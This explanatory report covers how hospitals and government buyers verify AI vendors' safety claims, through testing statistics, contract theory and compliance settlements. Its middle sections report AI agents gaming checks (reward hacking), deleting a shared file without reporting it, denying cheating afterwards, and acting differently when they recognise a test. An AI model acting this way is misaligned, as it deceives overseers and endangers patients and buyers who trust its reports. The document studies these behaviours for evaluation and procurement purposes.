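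After *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate that gives a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials. For large *n*, the solution is very close to 2.996/*n*.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
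|---|---|
| Below 6% | 50 |
| Below 1% | 300 |
| Below 2 in 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The remaining 5% matters if a vendor can retake the test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, even with fresh records each time, so a buyer needs to know how many times the vendor tried before passing.

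Requiring a perfect score can also fail good products. An assistant that invents a dose in one summary out of 1,000 has a tenth of the error rate that a 1% limit allows, but it would fail the 300-record test about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows a few mistakes is fairer. Finding up to four invented doses in 1,000 records also supports a claim of "below 1%", and the same assistant would almost always pass, but the hospital has to check 700 more summaries.

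The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the hospital made its 300 test records by lightly editing the files of ten patients, it would have something closer to ten trials than 300. An assistant that handles one version of a file correctly will probably handle the other 29 correctly too.

### Pieces Technologies and one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals generative AI that summarizes patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a rate below one in 100,000 for "severe" hallucinations and gave the same figure, written as 0.001%, for "critical" ones. Hallucinations here are false or misleading statements generated by the software.

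In September 2024 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. His investigation had found that the figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. At least four Texas hospitals used the software. Texas accused Pieces of violating the state's law against deceptive trade practices, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

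Under the rule of three, supporting a claim that fewer than one in 100,000 summaries contains a severe error takes about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. Four hospitals with 500 patients each would produce that many in five months at one summary per patient per day. Checking them would be much harder, since five minutes per summary adds up to 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of work for one full-time reviewer.

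A second AI system could do the checking, but it would miss some errors. If it caught half of the severe ones, the company would need 600,000 clean summaries instead of 300,000. The company would also need people to measure what share of severe errors the checker catches.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it believed its error rate was accurate. In a statement quoted by Alder in The HIPAA Journal, the company said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products". It said the agreement dealt only with how Pieces reported hallucination rates, using a classification based on severity, and that the industry had no common classification for errors in hospital summaries.

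The last point is fair, but it makes the advertised rate harder to interpret. One company might class a false penicillin allergy as severe and another as moderate. A vendor could lower its severe error rate by reclassifying such mistakes as moderate, without improving the software.

The settlement dealt with this problem through disclosure. Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that for five years, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it or hire an independent auditor to substantiate it. Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products. Pieces said the agreement was not a financial settlement. Hospitals can now ask better questions about the figure, but the settlement did not establish how often the software makes a severe error.

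### Harder cases and real users

Even a large, honestly run test may not match the conditions in which people use the product. Consider an assistant that invents a dose in 0.1% of simple records and 4% of complicated ones. If 5% of the test records are complicated, the assistant will fail on about 0.3% of the test. In an intensive care unit where 60% of records are complicated, it will fail on about 2.4%, or about eight times as often. A hospital can correct for this if the test report gives separate results for simple and complicated records.

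People are harder to account for in a test than records. Bean and colleagues (2026), at Oxford, ran a randomized study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios from a set of ten, some with the help of one of three language models. They had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* recounts that the models did well on their own. But people who used them chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

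The researchers traced the gap to the conversations. Participants and models exchanged incomplete information, and participants had trouble using the models' suggestions. A test that gives the model a complete description of a case does not measure either problem.

The study used imaginary cases and now-outdated models, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Its participants were not doctors, but medical training does not necessarily close the gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with its help. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve 50 physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone.

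A hospital most needs to know how many mistakes remain after a doctor has signed the note. If an AI scribe invents a fact in 1% of its drafts and doctors catch 80% of these, 0.2% of signed notes will contain one. If tired doctors catch only 30%, the figure rises to 0.7% with the same software. The Pentagon's operational tests are meant to include conditions such as fatigue. A hospital could plant mistakes in practice drafts and count how many its doctors find.

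### Updates and attackers

After an update, the hospital's count of clean trials starts again from zero, and the new version may behave very differently. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheat on tasks by fooling a check or breaking a rule instead of doing the work properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for the newer Opus 5.5. A buyer who had tested only the older model and expected the same rate from the newer one would have overestimated it more than threefold.

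Other updates change little. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two differ by about six runs, which could easily be chance. A buyer can't know in advance whether an update will change much, and GSA's clause requires vendors to report a harmful change only after they identify it.

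A failure rate measured on ordinary requests cannot predict how often a safeguard will fail against attackers, because they choose the requests most likely to succeed and adapt when a defense improves.

### Models that recognize a test

Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In its alignment research, OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioral tests, and cites work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will make it look more careful than it is in everyday use.

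A hospital's test records could easily be recognizable as fake. The patients might have invented names and unusually tidy histories, each with one suspiciously missing dose. A model that detected the pattern might check every dose twice during the test but not with real patients. Detecting the test probably matters most for behavior that depends on effort or rules, such as whether an agent skips a tedious check. It should matter less for mistakes that extra care can't prevent, such as missing a drug name that the microphone didn't pick up.

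OpenAI has tried to make its tests look more like ordinary use. In *deployment simulation*, it takes past conversations, protects the users' privacy, and has a new model write the next answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed awareness of being tested about as often in these replays as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. This is good evidence that realistic material helps. But researchers can count only the signs they detect, and a model might recognize a test without showing any.

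OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for bad behavior. A hospital has fewer options because it cannot see a model's training. But it can test the model on real records, with patients' permission, and mix these tests into routine work so that they look like any other request.

### Measuring how often agents cheat

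Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, is one behavior a buyer could specify, since several organizations now measure it. Suppose a hospital's agent must write a summary in which every dose matches the patient's record, and a program checks the match. If the agent can edit the record, it could invent a dose and then add it to the record. The summary would pass the check, and the record would now be wrong as well.

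Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 computer environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

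| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but smaller ones are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios also don't involve hospital work, and a model that rarely cheats may be weak elsewhere. Google's newest Gemini models, for example, were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in documents. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

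Independent work supports the view that the problem is common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to The Next Web, most of the models did not admit any wrongdoing when asked afterwards. A buyer therefore cannot rely on an agent's own account of its work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied conditions closer to those of an acceptance test. The 17 experiments used six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

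After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. The rate there was 70% among agents previously shown a cheat that had been accepted, but only 32% among agents previously shown an empty record. A hospital that runs several agents together should therefore test them together, and if it finds a cheat, it should remove it from any record the other agents can read.

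No public contract for a language model appears to set a maximum cheating rate, though many military agreements are secret or heavily redacted. Existing rules would allow one, since GSA's clause lets the government test for factors it chooses, and a Pentagon component can select its own benchmarks under the September 2026 instruction. The Pentagon has requested "minimal refusal rates," which shows that it is willing to ask for a number when it cares about a behavior.

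To set a limit on cheating, the buyer and vendor would have to decide whether it applies to the average rate or to the top of the confidence interval. With a limit of 5%, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass on its average of 4.1%, but the top of its confidence interval is well above the limit. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as cheating in the buyer's own tasks, because deleting an old draft might be tidying up in one office and destroying evidence in another. A vendor could reasonably add that the buyer controls some of the opportunities to cheat, since an agent without permission to edit patient records can't edit one to pass a check.

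### What better tests add and cost

The most direct way to deal with updates is to repeat the test after each one. If a reviewer needs five minutes per summary, 300 records take 25 hours for each new version. Frequent tests also produce false alarms. An assistant that invents a dose once in 1,000 summaries has about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in a year of monthly 300-record tests. The hospital should expect an occasional failure and investigate when there are more failures than the agreed rate would produce.

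Gray Swan hides its benchmark items so that developers can't train models on them. A hospital would find this harder, because a vendor that runs the model on its own servers receives every test record the hospital sends. The hospital would need contract terms that stop the vendor from keeping or studying the records, and a supply of new records in case some leak. It would also have to replace any failed cases it showed the vendor.

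Tests based on actual use offer the most realistic mix of requests. In its study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI used replayed conversations to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a summary of the work, reports that for types of misbehavior whose rates changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts. A hospital could do something similar by running last month's visits through a new version of its scribe before any doctor uses it.

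OpenAI considers traditional tests better than replays for rare but severe risks. A mistake that occurs once in 100,000 notes will probably not appear in a replay of 5,000, so the hospital still needs to test with records written to provoke it. Agents are also hard to replay because their actions depend on files and other systems that have since changed.

Watching the live system avoids having to recreate it, and shows whether doctors catch the mistakes. But patients may be harmed before the hospital has seen enough failures to act. If a new version invents a dose in 1% of summaries and the hospital checks 100 summaries a month, the first month's sample has a 37% chance of containing no invented dose.

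Some kinds of testing are beyond any single hospital. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, about 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards in twelve days. Hospitals can read the results for free. Outside reviewers may also be able to examine a developer's own tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November by the research organization Transluce, describes a six-week trial in which Transluce staff will work inside OpenAI. They will study how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and report to both OpenAI and the public. Their findings could help thousands of buyers judge OpenAI's figures, though each hospital would still have to count invented doses in its own records.

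## Why might contracts favor safeguards that are easy to check?

Reading thousands of AI-written summaries to count invented doses can take months of staff time, while confirming that a vendor keeps an access log may take an afternoon. A buyer with little money for testing therefore tends to require the log in the contract and leave out any requirement about invented doses. Whether this makes the product less safe depends on how the vendor responds. Two economic theories explain how a vendor can meet every term of a contract while neglecting something the buyer cares about more.

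### Paying for one task out of several

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies workers with several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

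Either side can be right, depending on whether work on one task makes the other harder or easier. A bonus for test scores draws effort away from creative lessons if time spent on basic skills leaves a teacher with less energy for them, but it helps both if preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier.

Leaving risk aside, the best rate of pay for the measured task in their model is B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much more work on one task raises the cost of the next unit of the other, and C₂₂ is how much more work on the unmeasured task raises the cost of its own next unit. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 2, C₂₂ is 1 and the tasks don't affect each other (C₁₂ = 0), the best rate is 3. It falls to 2.6 if the tasks compete slightly (C₁₂ = 0.2) and rises to 4 if they help each other (C₁₂ = −0.5).

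Sometimes a buyer does best by offering no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, though delays are common and unpleasant. A contractor paid for speed might neglect details that the homeowner can't easily measure. Commercial construction contracts often do reward finishing on time, because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. The VA could be like the commercial buyer if it tested its AI tools, while a 25-bed rural hospital is more like the homeowner.

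### A vendor with two kinds of safeguards

The same reasoning applies to an AI vendor. Let *c* be its effort on checkable safeguards, such as access logs, and *h* its effort on hard-to-check ones, such as finding out why its scribe records nonexistent allergies. The vendor earns 3 per unit of *c* under the contract and 1 per unit of *h* through its reputation. It chooses *c* and *h* to maximize earnings minus costs. The numbers are made up, but the direction of the results doesn't depend on their exact size.

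**The same staff work on both safeguards.** The total cost is (*c* + *h*)²/2, so the next unit of either safeguard costs *c* + *h*. Without the contract, *c* earns nothing and each unit of *h* earns 1, so the vendor works only on *h* and stops when the next unit costs 1, at *c* = 0 and *h* = 1. With the contract, each unit of *c* earns 3, while a unit of *h* costs the same and still earns 1. The vendor moves all the staff to *c* and stops when the next unit costs 3, at *c* = 3 and *h* = 0.

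**The costs are separate.** The cost is *c*²/2 + *h*²/2, so the next unit of *c* costs *c* and the next unit of *h* costs *h*. The vendor chooses *c* = 3 and *h* = 1, and *h* would also be 1 without the contract.

**Each makes the other cheaper.** The cost is *c*²/2 + *h*²/2 − 0.5*ch*. Setting the cost of the next unit equal to its earnings gives two equations:

*c* − 0.5*h* = 3

*h* − 0.5*c* = 1

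The first gives *c* = 3 + 0.5*h*. Putting this into the second gives 0.75*h* = 2.5, so *h* is about 3.33 and *c* about 4.67. Without the contract, the 3 becomes 0, so *c* = 0.5*h* and 0.75*h* = 1, and *h* is only about 1.33.

| How the costs interact | *h* without the contract | *h* with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Same staff | 1 | 0 |
| Separate | 1 | 1 |
| Each makes the other cheaper | 1.33 | 3.33 |

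Real cases can fall in between. If the two safeguards compete only slightly, with a cost of *c*²/2 + *h*²/2 + 0.2*ch*, the contract reduces *h* from 1 to about 0.42.

Most contracts set a minimum instead of paying by the unit, but the pattern is similar. A vendor that must reach *c* = 3 to win would choose *h* = 0 if the two safeguards share staff, *h* = 1 if their costs are separate, and *h* = 2.5 if each safeguard makes the other cheaper.

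The model covers a single period, but AI subscriptions often renew automatically. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) shows that standard payment rules can fail when customers can leave at any time. Being able to leave might also make reputation more valuable, but only if customers can tell when *h* has fallen.

### Quality that a contract cannot specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models when a government should hire a contractor instead of running a service itself. The contractor can work on cutting costs or improving quality, and nobody can specify either in advance. The contractor keeps the savings from a cost cut, while the government bears any loss of quality.

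Suppose effort *e* costs the contractor *e*, saves it 4√*e* and costs the government *e*/2 in lost quality. Their combined gain is highest when *e* is about 1.8. At that point, further effort saves 1.5 per unit, which equals its cost of 1 plus the 0.5 in lost quality. The contractor ignores the lost quality, so it raises *e* to 4.

A vendor with a fixed-price contract might do the same by replacing the doctors who review its AI scribe's mistakes with a cheap automated check. If the contract doesn't mention the doctors, the vendor can do this without breaching it. The vendor can therefore weaken a hard-to-check safeguard even when the costs are separate and nobody has rewarded it for anything else.

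The two theories can therefore imply opposite remedies. If a vendor neglects accuracy because the contract rewards too much paperwork, the buyer should reduce the paperwork, but should add a requirement if the vendor is cutting whatever the contract leaves out.

Hart and colleagues applied their theory to private prisons. The American Correctional Association's accreditation standards typically required a prison to have written rules on a subject without saying what the rules should contain. The more demanding food standards specified the number of meals, the calories and the time between meals. A hospital's written AI policy resembles the prisons' written rules, while a limit on how often the AI invents allergies resembles the calorie minimum. The comparison has limits, since Hart and colleagues had no systematic evidence on whether private prisons were worse than public ones.

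They thought private firms were well suited to making weapons because the government can set precise performance requirements. They considered health care a harder case because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has saved money by withholding care. The military buys language models from some of the same budgets as weapons, but it has some of the same difficulty as patients in judging what it gets, because a chatbot's judgment about which orders are unlawful is much harder to specify than a missile's range.

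### Logs, filters, refusals and monitoring

Logs can make other safeguards easier to check. For example, a hospital that stores drafts can count doctors' corrections. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) points out that documents such as model cards describe a system at one moment and can't detect later changes in its behavior. A log of outputs can help reveal those changes, but a log that records only who signed in does little to help anyone find an allergy the AI made up.

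When a vendor adds a ready-made filter to an AI scribe to block requests for help with poisoning, the work probably takes little time from the people who study the scribe's accuracy. At a small company, though, the same two engineers may do both jobs.

Refusal training fits the shared-staff case best, and the competition extends beyond staff time because the vendor adjusts a single model. Rewarding fewer refusals, as the Pentagon's proposed "minimal refusal rates" clause would, can also weaken the refusals that protect people. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) adds that refusal counts don't show whether an agent stayed within its authority. An agent that moves one patient's appointment as asked, but also cancels another patient's, is counted as having complied.

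Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI training in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They prove that, under their assumptions, training puts too little effort into any quality that the evaluation doesn't cover. Such a quality gets only 1 − λ of its proper weight, where λ measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the model's behavior. If λ is 0.6, the quality gets 40% of its proper weight.

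The proof assumes a fixed budget of effort, so evaluated and unevaluated qualities must compete for it, and that competition makes *h* fall. Wang and Huang accept that the shortfall shrinks when work on an evaluated quality also improves an unevaluated one. They expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, so doubling an agent's tools may require about four times as many tests to cover every pair. Many pairs may never matter, though, and a buyer can remove tools that the agent doesn't need.

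Documentation requirements can take time from clinical monitoring or make it easier, depending on who does the work. In a small hospital, one nurse may both complete the vendor questionnaires and compare the AI scribe's notes with recordings, so every extra form leaves less time for checking notes. A large hospital can have separate teams for these tasks, and good logs would save the monitoring team time.

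### What vendors tell public buyers

Researchers have only begun to apply these ideas to buying AI. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found a lack of theory-based models for judging US defense procurement, although the Pentagon spends about half a trillion dollars a year on contracts.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence. The study examined 39 fact sheets that AI vendors had completed for a coalition of state and local governments, and included interviews with 19 vendors and officials. Each sheet asks 23 open questions, including how well the system performs. Vendors were often clear about what a product was for, but 21 of the 39 sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned some measure of performance without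 giving a number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test data.

Agencies often relied instead on SOC 2 audits or ISO certificates, since no comparable certificates exist for a model's behavior. This fits the prediction that buyers will favor what they can check, but it does not show that the certificates drew effort away from testing. Some vendors may have tested their products thoroughly and kept the results private, because the sheets are voluntary and mostly public, and vendors worried about revealing sensitive information.

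*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes an "incentive gradient" toward evidence that is quick to produce. The paper attributes this gradient to the rush to deploy AI, competition between countries, and the convenience of simple tests. It presents the gradient as a reasonable expectation, not a proven cause, and draws its examples from 21 governance documents, including laws and voluntary frameworks.

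The paper uses "surface-level" evidence to mean tests of what a model does. A hospital that has only a security audit would consider such tests a great improvement. The paper accepts that they are enough for claims about bias or specified kinds of robustness. They can't rule out a hidden goal, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. The rate at which a model invents doses seems much closer to the claims that behavioral tests can support, so a hospital's main obstacle to measuring it is the cost of enough testing.

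### Does checkable mean shallow?

A checkable safeguard, such as a ban on agents editing patient records, can prevent a lot of harm. Even with shared staff, a buyer can gain from a contract that reduces *h* to zero. In the worked model, the vendor goes from one unit of *h* to three units of *c*, which triples total protection if both prevent the same harm per unit. Ignoring what the buyer pays, the contract leaves it worse off only if a unit of *h* prevents more than three times as much harm as a unit of *c*. A unit of *h* may well prevent that much more harm when the risk is invented allergies, but probably not when it is stolen passwords.

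Buyers can also make more safeguards checkable by spending more on checking them. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) suggests starting with a cheap evaluation and inspecting more closely only if the first result justifies it. A hospital could read 50 notes each month and pay for a review of 1,000 if it found two invented facts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends adversarial verification, in which someone tries to disprove a claim. It argues that this makes compliance harder to fake, though a well-funded organization might still manage it.

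People who worry about box-ticking often want better checks rather than fewer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", but they also want governments to require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defense.

Another argument for checkable requirements is that a shared minimum standard improves the weakest vendors. A company with no access controls has to add them or lose the sale. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) also describes audits as a way to narrow the information gap between companies and the people who rely on them. An unknown vendor with a good audit can then compete with a well-known one.

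But the floor has to apply to the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general system and a specialist that adapts it. In a simple version, each company earns 1 per unit of the product's final safety and pays the square of the safety it adds itself. Without rules, each adds 0.5, for a total of 1. If a rule requires only the specialist's product to reach 0.9, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.9. The developer's profit then rises from 0.75 to 0.9, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

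If the developer must also supply at least 0.6, the specialist still adds 0.5 and the total rises to 1.1. This matters for GSA's clause, which may not cover a developer that never handles government data. The result depends on whether the developer can predict that the specialist will make up the difference. A developer with thousands of customers may not change its model because of one small federal contract.

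The last argument is that buyers can't enforce vague duties, such as the "reasonable efforts" at accuracy in GSA's clause, but the hospital can at least enforce a specific requirement.

Checkable requirements may be especially valuable where reputation is weak. Suppose hospitals never learn which scribes record nonexistent allergies, so the vendor earns nothing for *h*. If the safeguards share staff or have separate costs, *h* is zero with or without a contract. But if each safeguard makes the other cheaper, the contract raises *h* from 0 to 2, because the logs make mistakes cheaper to find and fix. In that case, dropping the logging requirement because it seems superficial would leave patients worse off.

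### Telling the three cases apart

A researcher could measure a hard-to-check safeguard before and after a buyer adds a checkable requirement. The measurement should be independent, such as a count of invented facts in notes that the vendor hasn't seen. The researcher would also need to compare the results with those of similar vendors without the new requirement, because models improve even without it.

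Suppose a buyer starts requiring detailed logs, and all the scribes initially invent 10 facts per 1,000 notes. A year later, vendors without the requirement have reduced this to 7. The results for vendors with the requirement could then point to different cases (these numbers are also invented):

| Invented facts per 1,000 notes after a year | Most likely case |
|---|---|
| 9 | The logs took staff away from accuracy |
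| 7 | The costs were separate |
| 4 | The logs helped the vendor find and fix mistakes |

The error rate fell in every row, so a vendor could advertise an improvement even if the requirement had slowed its progress.

Staff records would help confirm the explanation. If the logging requirement drew effort away from studying mistakes, the people who used to do that work should have spent more hours on logs. If the logs helped, the improvement should be larger for vendors whose logs include the scribe's drafts than for those that record only who signed in. If vendors were cutting costs in the way Hart and colleagues describe, accuracy work would shrink under fixed-price contracts even where no buyer had added a logging requirement.

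## Have certificates and attestations matched what vendors built?

Only records of real products can show whether vendors behave as these theories predict. Few disputes about language model safeguards have reached a court. Older cases about health record software, laboratory machines and defense networks are more useful, because the government compared what a company had stated with what it had built. In several of them, a company had reported a safeguard that the government alleged, or the company later admitted, was missing or incomplete, which is a more basic problem than a shallow safeguard.

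### Sixteen drug codes in health record software

In 2009 Congress created incentive payments for healthcare providers that adopted certified electronic health records. To get its software certified, a company had to attest that the software met the government's criteria and pass a test by an approved independent body. One criterion required the software to be able to retrieve any standardized drug code from a complete database. These codes let different programs refer to the same medicine.

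eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, passed. In 2017 the company and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit over how it had done so. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* sets out the government's allegation that the company had simply typed the 16 codes needed for the test into its software. If so, the software could handle every drug in the test without being able to look up the others.

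The government also alleged that the software did not accurately record users' actions in its audit log and, in some situations, did not reliably check for drug interactions. Audit logs are among the easiest safeguards to confirm, since a tester can see within minutes that one exists. But to check whether the log is accurate, the tester has to perform a series of actions and compare them with the entries.

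The settlement included no finding of liability, so these remain allegations. It also covered claims that eClinicalWorks paid customers kickbacks to promote its product, so the $155 million doesn't measure how serious the false drug codes were.

Stanley Nachimson, a health technology expert quoted in RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, compared the case to Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. Testers could have made such cheating much harder by drawing the codes at random on test day. If the database had 10,000 codes and the software contained 16 of them, there would have been only about a 2.5% chance that any of 16 randomly drawn codes matched. A hospital that tests every new version of its AI scribe on the same records has the same weakness.

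The settlement went beyond testing to cover how eClinicalWorks found and fixed mistakes after certification, when doctors were using its software. For five years, an independent organization had to assess the company's software quality controls and report to the government twice a year. The company also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, provide updated software free and let customers move their data to a rival without penalty.

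### Illumina's security claims

Illumina, which sold US agencies machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle a lawsuit about the machines' software. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that Illumina had sold machines with security vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2023, had not given its product security staff enough support, and had falsely claimed to follow cybersecurity standards, including those of NIST and the International Organization for Standardization.

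Illumina denied the accusations and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*. This settlement also included no finding of liability, and the government's announcement does not mention anyone exploiting the vulnerabilities.

If the allegations are true, they fit Hart and colleagues' theory that a contractor saves money on quality that the contract does not specify well. An agency can easily read a statement that a machine follows a standard, but it has trouble seeing how many engineers look for vulnerabilities. The case is weaker evidence that checkable requirements draw effort away from other work, because the government did not allege that Illumina moved engineers from security to paperwork, and the company may have underfunded security for some other reason.

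### A score of 104 that should have been −142

Defense contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) must follow NIST's SP 800-171, a list of 110 security controls for contractors' own networks. Many contractors have scored their own compliance. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each control it lacks, depending on how much damage the gap could do. The lowest possible score is −203.

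MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. Only about 22% of the 110 controls were in place, according to Skadden's *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (2025). MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

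MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025 and, unlike eClinicalWorks and Illumina, accepted responsibility for a list of facts. The Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists the two scores and the late correction among them. The company also admitted using an outside email host without making sure the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate level. Skadden writes that the company knew its score was wrong when it submitted it, but the Justice Department does not list this among the admitted facts.

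The consultant's work shows that an outsider could check these controls. But a checkable safeguard offers little assurance if nobody checks it, and the false score stayed in the Pentagon's records for almost two and a half years. In the worked model of a vendor with two kinds of safeguards, the buyer receives the checkable ones it pays for, but the Army and Air Force did not fully receive theirs.

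MORSECORP's later scores offer some evidence in favor of outside assessment. In June 2023 it submitted a score of 57, also from a third party, JD Supra reports. That was still well below 110, but 199 points higher than the consultant's score eleven months earlier. The subpoena may have contributed as much to the improvement as the consultant did. JD Supra also notes that there was no indication that anyone had compromised protected information.

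A smaller case from June 2026 followed the same pattern. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, had given itself a perfect score of 110. The Pentagon's assessment center audited the company in 2024 and gave it a negative score, according to the government's account in the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). LOGZONE paid $507,144 to resolve its liability for knowingly failing to meet the cybersecurity requirements, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

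In a similar dispute in military healthcare, the insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net agreed in February 2025 to pay about $11.25 million over claims that they had not met SP 800-53, the control catalog that FedRAMP uses. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* notes that both companies denied the allegations.

### What CMMC was meant to change

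The Pentagon announced CMMC, its certification program for contractors' cybersecurity, in 2020. One phase would have replaced many self-assigned scores with outside assessments, but the department suspended it in July 2026, four months before it was due to begin.

Level 2 of the program is for contractors that handle CUI. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains that they need an assessment every three years. The department expected about 35% of all its contractors to need a Level 2 assessment from an approved private firm, and only 2% to be able to assess themselves at that level. Under Level 3, the strictest, government staff would do the assessment.

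The department planned to introduce these requirements in phases:

| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2025 | Self-assessments | In force |
| Two | November 2026 | Level 2 assessments by private firms | Suspended |
| Three | November 2027 | Level 3 assessments by the government | Under review |
| Four | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | Under review |

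The main reasons officials gave for the suspension were that the costs were driving small businesses away from defense work and that there were too few assessors, Lopez (2026) reports in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. Assessors were indeed scarce, and by late 2025 the program had only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. If contractors had needed 20,000 assessments a year, each organization would have had to complete more than 200.

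Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) says that under the suspension, contracting officers must also remove requirements for outside assessments from existing solicitations and contracts. Contractors must still implement the security controls.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the change by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security", as quoted in SimIS's *Pentagon CIO on CMMC Reform*. She criticized CMMC as a check at one point in time and wants continuous security. This is a fair criticism of an assessment done every three years. But for now the department relies on self-assessments and some government-led ones, and a self-assessment can go out of date just as quickly. MORSECORP's score was wrong for years under self-assessment.

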